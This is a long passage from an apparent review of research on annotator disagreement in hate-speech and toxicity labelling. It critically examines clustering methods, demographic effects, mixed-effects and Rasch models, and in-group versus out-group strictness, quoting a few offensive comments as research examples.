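Comparing annotators directly with each other avoids the need for a gold label. In *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach*, Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh (2020) built a network of the Wikipedia annotators, linking any two who had labelled the same comment and weighting each link by how well the two agreed. They then used the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds communities whose members have stronger links with each other than with outsiders.

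The number of communities Wich and colleagues found depended heavily on how they measured agreement. The plain agreement rate produced four, while Cohen's kappa (a chance-corrected coefficient for two people) and Krippendorff's alpha each produced ten. Both coefficients are undefined when two people have given the same label to every comment they share, and many pairs shared only one. Wich and colleagues deleted the links between pairs with undefined coefficients, which reduced the number of links from 1,560,078 to 691,229. This removed only links between people who had never disagreed, while two people who disagreed about their only shared comment stayed linked. A fourth measure, which gave more weight to agreement over many comments and needed no deletions, again produced four communities.

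With alpha as the measure, four communities had at least 250 members. Agreement was 0.484, 0.500 and 0.498 within three of them and 0.314 within the fourth, compared with 0.441 for the whole pool. Merging the two most coherent communities gave 0.495, so there was little reason to separate them. The method had mainly separated people who agree fairly well from those who don't, and the second group may have little in common. Classifiers trained on the four communities' labels scored within 1.5 points of one another on the whole pool's labels, and only two of the four were the best at predicting their own community's labels.

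Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, searched for groups that oppose each other. For a set of yes/no votes $G$ on one post, let $a(G)$ be the squared difference between the share of yes votes and the share of no votes. It is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. If the annotators form two groups with votes $G_1$ and $G_2$, the polarisation index of the post is

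$$P=\frac{a(G_1)+a(G_2)}{2}\,\bigl(1-a(G)\bigr)$$

The index $P$ is high when each group agrees internally but the two groups disagree. *Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021) gives examples with two groups of three annotators. If one group all votes yes and the other all votes no, $P=1$. If one no voter switches to yes, agreement within that group falls to 1/9, agreement among all six rises from 0 to 1/9, and $P$ drops to about 0.49.

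In their 2020 study, Akhtar and colleagues tried every way of dividing the annotators into two groups and kept the division with the highest average $P$. Five annotators allow 15 divisions, but each extra person roughly doubles the number, so the search is impossible for thousands of people. The best of many divisions will also show some polarisation even if everyone votes at random. A fair test would compare its polarisation with that of the best division of shuffled votes, but the study doesn't do this.

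Agreement within the groups was not much higher than agreement overall:

| Tweets about | All annotators | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Racism | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Homophobia | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

On the sexism data, a classifier trained on group 2's labels found 91 percent of the sexist tweets, compared with 71 percent for one trained on the overall majority labels, but a larger share of its flags were false alarms. A lower threshold would produce both effects. The racism results also improved, but the test set contained only about 20 racist tweets.

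Akhtar and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the groups reflected people's backgrounds. For their 2021 dataset, they recruited some migrants as annotators, so they could group people by background without searching for the groups. The index also leaves out which group did the flagging, so it can't show whether one group is stricter or the groups are sensitive to different things.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a measure of how much a grouping explains. Its Group Association Index divides the agreement within a group by the agreement between its members and everyone else, so a value of 1 means that membership makes no difference. The researchers applied it to known demographic groups, including 4,309 people from eight world regions who rated the offensiveness of 4,554 social-media posts. The index was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.36 for people from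 sub-Saharan Africa, but close to 1 for men and for women. The index can be high even when members of a group agree little with each other, as with the North Americans, whose agreement was only 0.143.

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether a value could be due to chance by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculating the index each time. Clusters found from the labels would need a stricter test. The algorithm groups raters who agree with each other, so the index will tend to exceed 1 whatever the data. A researcher would have to shuffle the labels many times and repeat the clustering after each shuffle.

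### Types, or slices of a continuum

Clusters can appear even where no distinct types exist. If annotators' thresholds follow a bell curve and a researcher splits it in the middle, the averages of the two halves lie 1.6 standard deviations apart, even though annotators just on either side of the split have almost identical thresholds. Researchers also often choose the number of clusters for convenience. Wich and colleagues chose 30 for their plot of the Wikipedia annotators because it was manageable.

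Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, grouped annotators by pairwise agreement and trained classifiers with a separate output for each cluster. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of annotators on any post, usually three. Across 13 hate-speech datasets, these classifiers averaged an F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for classifiers trained on the majority vote. But seven of the datasets had so few annotators that each one became a cluster. In the other six, the clustered version averaged about 72 and a version with one output per annotator about 71, against 64 for the majority vote. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping annotators' labels separate rather than from clustering them.

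The clusters can depend as much on the choice of software as on the annotators. *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) used 18 combinations of model and data compression to cluster annotators' behaviour on news sentences that might be politically biased. The same labels produced from 5 to 19 clusters. Only two combinations reached a silhouette score of 0.5 (on a scale from −1 to 1), the usual standard for moderately well-separated clusters.

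More labels per post would make real groups easier to distinguish from accidental ones. In *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied four toxicity and hate-speech datasets and found that most posts had some polarisation that no division of the annotators could explain. They therefore compared each group with random groups of the same size. Their estimates became stable only at about 20 annotations per post, but many datasets have five.

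## How much demographic groups explain and how much is individual

Clusters found from labels alone may not correspond to any recognisable kind of person. When a dataset also records its annotators' age, gender, race or country, researchers can check whether the strict ones tend to come from the same groups. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) divides a judgment into a baseline for the post, a deviation typical of the annotator's demographic group, and a part peculiar to the individual. As an equation, annotator $j$'s rating of post $n$ is

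$$y_{nj}=\mu+p_n+g_j+a_j+e_{nj}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $p_n$ is how much worse than average the post seems to people in general, $g_j$ is the deviation of the annotator's group, and $a_j$ is the annotator's own deviation from that group. The remainder $e_{nj}$ covers personal reactions to this particular post as well as plain inconsistency. A higher $a_j$ means a stricter annotator, the opposite of severity in the Rasch model.

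A difference between groups can be statistically significant and still be small compared with the differences within each group. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, had crowd workers from 50 countries score the same social-media comments for toxicity. Across 18,125 ratings, the differences between countries were highly significant, but individual raters varied more than countries did. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that a rater's cultural zone explains some variation in safety ratings that age, gender and ethnicity do not. The two findings are compatible, since culture can add to what other demographic variables explain while most of the variation remains between individuals.

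### Group differences in POPQUORN

Self-selected crowd workers are a poor basis for comparing groups. For the POPQUORN dataset, Pei and Jurgens (*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, 2023) recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. For offensiveness, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"). The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most for those. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29.

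Estimated ratings of the same comment differed between some demographic groups. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher, White annotators 0.10 lower, and Hispanic or Latino annotators 0.41 lower. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher and those aged 25 to 29 rated them 0.19 lower. Non-binary annotators rated comments 0.24 points lower than men. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

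Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores the same comments had received in an older dataset. White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the old scores, against about 0.4 for Black and for Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens took this as a sign that White people had probably produced the old scores. But in a sample that mirrors the US population, about six of a comment's nine raters would be White and only one would be Black. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so with agreement between raters at 0.29, it should correlate about one and a half times as strongly with any outside score. That would account for nearly all of the gap.

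Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, also found little difference between men and women. The four tasks were to judge emotion in headlines, similarity between words, sentiment, and whether a speaker believes a statement. Charts of the ratings seemed to show gender differences in all four. The researchers then shuffled the gender labels among the annotators, as Prabhakaran and colleagues later did, and found that chance could explain the differences in most tasks. The exception was sentiment, where men chose the intermediate answers more often.

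None of the four tasks involved offence, so this is only indirect evidence about it. The headline data came from just three men and three women, who can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference there. The test's design is sound, however, because it shuffles people rather than ratings.

### How a few strict people can look like a group

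Ratings by the same person are not independent. A strict annotator who reads 50 posts produces 50 strict ratings, and an analysis that treats them as 50 separate pieces of evidence will be too confident about that person's group. In this invented example, two groups of four annotators each read 50 comparable posts:

| | Flags by each annotator, out of 50 | Total flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
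| Group A | 8, 9, 11, 32 | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Group B | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 40 of 200 | 20% |

If all 400 labels were independent, the gap of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of 4.3 points, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time. But the whole gap comes from one person in group A. The other three members flagged 19 percent of their posts, slightly less than group B. When the calculation uses one flagging rate per annotator, the standard error rises to 11.5 points, more than the gap. Giving everyone four times as many posts would make the first calculation more misleading. At the same flagging rates, its standard error would halve, although the result would still depend on the same eight people.

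The usual remedy is a random intercept for each annotator, a term in the regression that gives every person their own baseline. This is the $a_j$ in the equation above. Pei and Jurgens had included a random intercept for each comment but none for annotators. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, ran the analysis again with both:

| Difference in rating | Size | Standard error, comment intercepts only | Standard error, annotator intercepts added |
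|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with Asian annotators | +0.18 | 0.045 | 0.160 |
| Hispanic or Latino compared with Asian annotators | −0.41 | 0.078 | 0.279 |
| Non-binary annotators compared with men | −0.23 | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| Women compared with men | −0.02 | 0.020 | 0.072 |

The differences hardly changed in size, but their standard errors more than tripled, and no demographic effect was still statistically significant. The large standard errors for Hispanic and non-binary annotators suggest that each group had fewer than ten people.

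The increase in the standard errors also makes it possible to estimate how much annotators differ. If each person gives $m$ ratings, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in ratings of the same comment that comes from lasting differences between people, then ignoring those differences makes the standard error of a group comparison too small by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=50$ and a factor of 3.6, $\rho$ is about 0.24. Fifty ratings from one person are therefore as informative about that person's group as single ratings from about four different people. Together with the alpha of 0.29, this gives a rough breakdown of the variation in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. About 30 percent lies between comments, 17 percent between individuals, and 2 percent between groups defined by race and age. The remaining half comes from people's reactions to particular comments and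 from inconsistency in how each person rates. Some of the 2 percent is probably chance too.

Race may still matter. The 95 percent interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to +0.50, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a difference of half a point. Asian annotators are also an awkward comparison group because there were probably only about 20 of them. Black annotators' ratings were 0.29 points higher than White annotators', and that comparison includes more people. Judging from the published standard errors, the standard error of this difference appears to be around 0.1. If so, the difference would remain significant even with annotator intercepts.

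The same problem can affect comparisons between people and language models. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) raises the possibility that a model that seems to share one group's views of offensiveness is instead matching a few prolific annotators in that group, because a small number of people often contribute many of a dataset's labels.

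### From the group average to the single annotator

Even a real difference between groups may be a poor guide to any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy, which sociologists have discussed since the 1950s. In POPQUORN, by the same rough estimate, individual annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points. If Black annotators' average really is 0.29 points above White annotators', a randomly chosen Black annotator would be stricter than a randomly chosen White annotator about 65 percent of the time.

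In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership helps to predict an individual's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 Americans gave to social-media comments, about 22 each. Their baseline classifier processed each comment with a shared language model, then used a separate output layer for each annotator to learn that person's labelling habits. A second version added a layer for each demographic group between the language model and the annotator layers. A third had the same extra layers but assigned annotators at random to groups of the same sizes as the real ones. This let the researchers check whether any improvement came from the demographic information or just from the larger network.

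The scores below are F1, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes:

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between versions was significant, and the random groups often scored highest. Groups based on education and sexual orientation did no better. However, all three versions had learned from each annotator's own labels. Knowing that an annotator is 60 adds little to that, but it could still help predict the labels of someone whose earlier labels are not available.

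For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues combined five datasets, including POPQUORN, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

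When the test annotators had also appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial further gain. An ID number cannot help with new annotators. Demographics hardly helped with them either, although a real link between, say, age and offence should have carried over.

The gain on familiar annotators came mostly from the model using profiles to identify individuals. When the researchers divided annotators by how common their profiles were, the model improved most for people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test set. There was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description identifies her as well as an ID number would.

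In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) guessed annotators' demographics from their answers to a survey, then used the guesses to predict toxicity ratings. The guesses worked about as well as the true demographics, so demographics may add little useful information beyond the survey answers.

Orlikowski and colleagues note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023. In that study, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. All the annotators in *Beyond Demographics* were from the United States, so the study could not test the effect of nationality, which may be more informative than age or gender for some posts. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* gives an example in which a small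 language model correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would take offence at a post on a historically sensitive topic, although most annotators did not.

### Effects that depend on the post

In that example the annotator's nationality matters because of what the post is about. A model that gives each group one average deviation $g_j$ would miss this. If older people are stricter about slurs and more lenient about sarcasm, their average may look like everyone else's. Maurer and colleagues therefore looked for interactions, meaning cases in which the effect of one characteristic depends on another. They used four English datasets that keep each annotator's own ratings:

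| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 13,036 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3,556 | 1,385 | 17,693 |
| D3CODE, toxicity, annotators from several world regions | 4,402 | 4,309 | 139,379 |
| The toxicity dataset that Orlikowski and colleagues used in 2023 | 97,489 | 10,958 | 221,087 |

The researchers measured more than 300 properties of each post, such as its length, the number of slurs and the number of named people, and dropped those that largely duplicated others. They used a regression to predict each rating from the remaining properties and the annotator's characteristics. The regression also included interactions between pairs of annotator characteristics and between those characteristics and the post's properties, with random intercepts for annotators and posts. For POPQUORN, it had 455 effects.

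With so many effects, some will look large by chance. Maurer and colleagues used a Bayesian multilevel model, which combines the data with a starting assumption, called a prior, about how large each effect is likely to be. Their prior, the horseshoe, pulls small or uncertain effects almost to zero but barely changes large, well-supported ones. They counted an effect only if its 90 percent interval excluded zero.

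No demographic characteristic remained by itself in POPQUORN or Measuring Hate Speech. Most of the terms that did remain, 5 of 7 in POPQUORN and 11 of 15 in Measuring Hate Speech, were properties of the posts, such as negative or hateful words. The others were interactions. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In Measuring Hate Speech, at the two political extremes, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These two effects would partly cancel out in an average over all annotators.

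One surviving interaction arose from the chance assignment of posts to annotators. Hindu annotators seemed to find posts with many misspellings, slang terms and foreign characters less hateful. Maurer and colleagues inspected the data and found that more Hindu annotators had received such posts, and that they tended to rate them as not hateful.

D3CODE has about 32 ratings per post, enough to test whether the findings would hold for new annotators. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided its annotators into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. About half of the surviving effects appeared in both. Concern for protecting vulnerable people, a moral value, was the only annotator characteristic that survived by itself in both halves. The effects that didn't recur may still be real, because a real effect that is only just strong enough to survive will often do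 so in one half but not the other.

The researchers analysed three separate subsets of the fourth dataset, each with different posts and annotators. Two annotator variables remained in all three analyses: whether the person was fine with seeing the post, and whether they thought it should be removed. These attitudes predict ratings well but do little to explain them, because wanting a post removed is almost the same as calling it toxic.

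### What the 2026 analysis could have missed

The horseshoe prior makes the analysis cautious, so it can miss a modest but real group difference, especially when the model estimates hundreds of other effects alongside it. The analysis may have missed a real gap between Black and White annotators in POPQUORN. The main model compared other races directly with White annotators and did not detect the gap, though a plain regression would probably find it significant.

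The samples were also smaller than the full datasets. Maurer and colleagues kept only posts with at least three annotators who had each rated at least ten posts, and removed annotators who had not answered the demographic questions. This left 3,556 of the roughly 50,000 comments in Measuring Hate Speech. The three subsets of the toxicity dataset covered about 16 percent of it, because the software could not handle a model of the full dataset. The researchers acknowledge that some effects would probably have remained with more data.

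The surviving interactions may also be spurious, for a different reason. A random intercept allows for an annotator who is strict about everything, but not for one who is unusually strict about slurs. If a few of POPQUORN's older annotators react very strongly to slurs, this can appear in the model as an effect of age, just as one strict person appeared as a strict group in the analysis of the invented groups. Preventing this would require a random slope, which lets annotators differ in how they react to hateful words as well as in how strict they are overall. Maurer and colleagues considered random slopes infeasible, since the seven models took almost 58 days to run even without them.

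### Intersecting identities

The interaction between age and politics is an example of intersectionality, in which a combination of identities can have effects that none of them has alone. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for such combinations in ratings of chatbot conversations. Their 252 raters, from the United States and India, judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had between 60 and 104 raters, far more than posts have in most datasets. If a rater marked a conversation unsafe on any of the safety questions, the study counted that rater as judging it unsafe.

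Homan and colleagues also used Bayesian multilevel models with random intercepts for raters and conversations. With the other characteristics held constant, neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but the combination did. South Asian women were substantially less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to call one unsafe. An analysis of gender alone would have averaged these opposite tendencies.

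These groups are small. The study had 24 East Asian raters across all genders, and its finding that education has a distinctive effect among Indigenous raters is based on ten people. A random intercept keeps the model from treating one person's many ratings as independent, but it doesn't make ten people representative of a population.

A model with only rater and conversation intercepts accounted for 58.8 percent of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent, and adding the intersections did not raise it further. A small rise is expected because a rater's intercept already includes the average effect of everything that stays the same about that person. The demographic terms mainly attribute to groups some of the variation that was attributed to individuals in the first model. Without the intercepts, the other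 variables accounted for 28.1 percent of the variation, or 29.7 percent with the intersections, but those figures include the phase of data collection, which affected ratings more than any demographic characteristic did.

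## The annotator's identity and the group a post targets

An annotator can be strict about attacks on one group and lenient about attacks on another. The basic Rasch model may therefore be unrealistic in giving each annotator a single severity, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns. Psychometricians call it differential rater functioning when a person's threshold shifts with the kind of case they are judging. Researchers on hate speech mostly study shifts that depend on the group a post targets, comparing in-group annotators, who belong to that group, with out-group annotators, who don't.

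### A separate adjustment for each target

The Rasch model can allow for such shifts with one more term:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k + \beta_{jm}$$

Here $\beta_{jm}$ is annotator $j$'s adjustment for comments that target group $m$. The model adds this term but subtracts severity, so a positive $\beta_{jm}$ means that the annotator is stricter about comments targeting that group. If an annotator would otherwise flag a comment with a probability of 0.50, an adjustment of +0.5 raises the probability to 0.62, and one of −0.5 lowers it to 0.38.

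Sachdeva and colleagues looked for these shifts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They first fitted one model to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and another to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting White people. The 4,276 annotators who had rated both kinds each received two severities. An annotator's "lean" is their severity for comments targeting White people minus their severity for comments targeting Black people. Higher severity means more leniency, so an annotator with a positive lean is stricter when the target is Black.

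The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for White annotators. As odds ratios these are 1.42 and 0.97. If the median Black annotator had an even chance of flagging a comment targeting a White person, the chance would be 59 percent for an equally hateful comment targeting a Black person. For the median White annotator it would be 49 percent. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient towards comments about themselves, but this must be a slip, since the results show the reverse.)

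The gap between the two medians is more meaningful than either median alone, because the zero points of the lean and the severity scale are both conventions. Analysts usually set the pool's average severity to zero, and that choice alone would put the White majority's median close to zero.

Leans varied widely within both groups, and many people leaned the opposite way from their group's median. Some of this spread is estimation error, because the 7,333 annotations amount to fewer than two comments targeting White people per annotator. When Sachdeva and colleagues estimated the $\beta_{jm}$ terms directly, most were not significantly different from zero. The data therefore support a modest average difference between the groups but provide little information about any particular annotator.

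A third model, fitted to 55,603 annotations, replaced the individual adjustments with one for each combination of annotator race and target race. Most groups were stricter about comments targeting their own race, and the effect was significant for White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. It was not significant for Latino annotators, although they gave many ratings. A few annotators who are unusually strict about one target could produce an own-race effect, because the model adjusts only for each annotator's overall severity.

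Some differences appear only in the more detailed questions, so a dataset with a single yes/no label for hate speech would not record them. More than 50 people rated a comment claiming that women don't need to be funny. Women found it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both groups generally agreed that it was not hate speech.

Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 ratings from the same corpus, all of comments targeting people of colour. Annotators' race affected which kinds of language went with high hate scores, but this explained only 1.9 percent of the variation left after accounting for the shared pattern and the average racial difference. White annotators gave slightly higher scores on average. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a lean compares one person's strictness towards two targets.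 Suppose Black annotators flag 40 percent of comments targeting Black people and 30 percent of the others, while White annotators flag 45 percent of both. Only the Black annotators lean towards their own group, but the White annotators still flag more of the comments targeting Black people.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found only a mild general tendency for annotators to be stricter about posts targeting their own group, but a strong effect for transgender annotators and targets.

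### Posts that mention a group without attacking it

Many posts about a group are arguments, news or conversation. Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that White and non-White annotators rated tweets about Black people differently, especially on certain topics. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) lists police brutality, antiracist politics and empowering history among those topics. Sachdeva and colleagues reported that White and Black annotators differed most on antiracist politics. A single adjustment per target group would average over these topics.

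Goyal and colleagues ran a larger comparison with three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites, for a total of 382,500 annotations. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

The average differences were small. In this table, a figure above 1 means that the pool was more likely than the control pool to choose a worse rating:

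| Label | African American pool, odds ratio | LGBTQ pool, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The regression did not give each rater a separate baseline, so its significance tests may overstate the evidence, as in the first analysis of POPQUORN. The largest odds ratios were for the threat label, but the pools' average threat ratings differed by a full point on at most 0.5 percent of the comments.

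The control pool's average toxicity score differed from that of each of the other two pools by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12 percent of the comments. These disagreements went in both directions. All five control raters, but none of the African American raters, gave a toxic rating to a comment mocking the media for treating a suspect as "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". The reverse happened with a comment complaining that a news story had not mentioned that "the killer was black and the victims were white". Four of the five control raters, but none of the LGBTQ raters, flagged "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family".

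Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the largest gaps, so they are not typical. With five raters per pool, some large gaps will occur by chance. If individual ratings of a disputed comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random pools of five would differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of such comments. The dataset was designed so that about two thirds of all comments mentioned an identity, so the 71 percent that Goyal and colleagues stress among high-disagreement comments is only slightly above average. Among comments with no disagreement, the share was about half. Comparing these pools with randomly formed ones would show how much of the disagreement the raters' identity explains.

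The researchers also trained a classifier on each pool's labels, using BERT, a language model from 2018. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one:

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
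| Civil Comments, real news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on labels from LGBTQ annotators scored best on two test sets and worst on the third, and the reverse was true of the one trained on labels from African American annotators. The test labels did not come from the specialised pools, so a lower score doesn't show that a classifier served its own community worse. Compared with the control classifier, the one trained on African American annotators' labels was better at recognising harmless comments containing "muslim" but worse with those containing "gay" and "queer".

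### When out-group annotators are stricter

In a more recent dataset, in-group annotators were often less strict than out-group annotators, the opposite of the pattern in the Berkeley corpus. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, took 2,520 statements about eight groups from the machine-generated ToxiGen collection. They recruited 828 Americans, and three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each statement from 1 to 5. Ratings above 3 counted as toxic. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write comments before and after the statements, which added 4,302 items.

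The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues speak of "missed harm" when only the in-group found a post toxic and "amplified harm" when only the out-group did. Amplified harm was more common overall:

| Target group | Which annotators saw more toxicity |
|---|---|
| Black people, LGBTQ people, women | Out-group |
| Jewish people | Out-group, judging by amplified harm |
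| Asian people | In-group |
| Latinos, Mexicans, Muslims | Roughly balanced |

Chance could account for much of the 27.5 percent disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.47, depending on the target group. I calculate roughly that, at that level of agreement, two panels of three people drawn at random from one population would disagree on more than a fifth of the posts. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a group difference, because chance would produce about as much missed harm as amplified harm.

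These findings complicate a recommendation by Sachdeva and colleagues, who proposed interventions to make majority-group annotators as sensitive as minority annotators. In ModelCitizens, greater sensitivity among out-group annotators would bring their labels closer to those of in-group annotators for statements about Asian people. It would widen the gap for statements about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, which out-group annotators already judged more strictly than in-group annotators did.

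Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard. A Llama model trained on those labels matched the in-group's judgment on 75.2 percent of 669 test posts, compared with 72.3 percent for one trained on out-group labels. But one trained on the majority vote of both groups reached 74.9 percent, only about two posts fewer than the model trained on in-group labels.

### Why the direction can reverse

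Annotators who belong to the targeted group have good reason to be stricter about real attacks, since they may recognise a coded insult that others miss or feel its effect more strongly. In *The Marley Hypothesis*, Black students saw more racism than White students, both in isolated incidents and in wider systems, and differences in historical knowledge helped explain the gap. However, the Black and White students attended different universities, so race was not the only difference between them.

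A similar effect occurs between groups that aren't defined by race or gender. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of vaccination could flag comments about either side. Participants flagged 55.3 percent of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4 percent of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. The two sides were about equally likely to flag comments overall. The effect is small, but it suggests that people can be stricter about attacks on their own group even if it has no history of facing discrimination.

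Speech from inside a group can have the opposite effect. Some communities have reclaimed slurs as terms of pride or affection among themselves. An out-group annotator may see only a slur where an in-group annotator recognises a greeting or a joke. Annotators can also misread an unfamiliar dialect, for example by taking an ordinary phrase in African American English as aggressive. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), in which annotators labelled emotions in tweets, offers some indirect evidence for this. In-group annotators tended to agree with each other more than out-group annotators did, but the largest difference in kappa was only 0.07.

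A dataset's mix of posts can then determine which annotators look stricter. Suppose in-group annotators flag 80 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless speech from inside the group, while out-group annotators flag 70 percent and 30 percent:

| Share of posts that are attacks | Flagged by in-group | Flagged by out-group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 66% |
| 67% | 57% | 57% |
| 40% | 38% | 46% |

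Each group of annotators behaves the same way in every row. The in-group annotators are better at telling the two kinds of post apart, with a $d'$ of about 2.1 against 1.0, but they look strict in one dataset and lenient in another if only total flags are counted. In the middle row, a comparison of averages would find no difference between the groups. This may partly explain the small odds ratios in the study by Goyal and colleagues, where the comments included both kinds of disagreement.

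This explanation doesn't fit ModelCitizens well, because a language model wrote its statements, so no member of the group was speaking. The wording of the question is a more likely cause. Annotators judged whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so out-group annotators had to predict other people's reactions. When in doubt, they may have called a post toxic if they thought of the group as a frequent target. Suvarna and colleagues similarly suggest that greater sensitivity towards some groups in the United States leads outsiders to overestimate harm. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require the same people to rate the same posts both for themselves and on behalf of the target group.

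Missing context adds to the problem because annotators have to imagine who is speaking and why. For example, one ToxiGen statement about Asian people contains the recommendation "to keep them from coming here in the first place", but it is unclear who "they" are. When Suvarna and colleagues added surrounding comments, disagreement between in-group and out-group annotators fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. The added context also made annotators more likely to call posts about Muslims, women and Black people toxic, and less likely to do so for posts about the other groups.

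### Disagreement inside a community

If in-group annotators understand posts about their community better, they might be expected to agree on them. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested this with slurs that Black people, LGBTQ people and women have partly reclaimed. Each of the 21 annotators belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they worked on. There were 100 posts for each slur, and the annotators answered questions about how the author was using it. They also decided twice whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the community and then assuming that the author did not.

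Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low on every question:

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What kind of reclamation is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Alpha can be low even when nearly all annotators would report most of the posts, as with the lopsided set of hateful images, so the negative value for the n-word doesn't necessarily mean that Black annotators were split over its use by outsiders. For both the n-word and the f-word, annotators were less likely to want a post reported when they imagined an in-group author. The text was the same whichever author they imagined, so the imagined author's identity affected the label.

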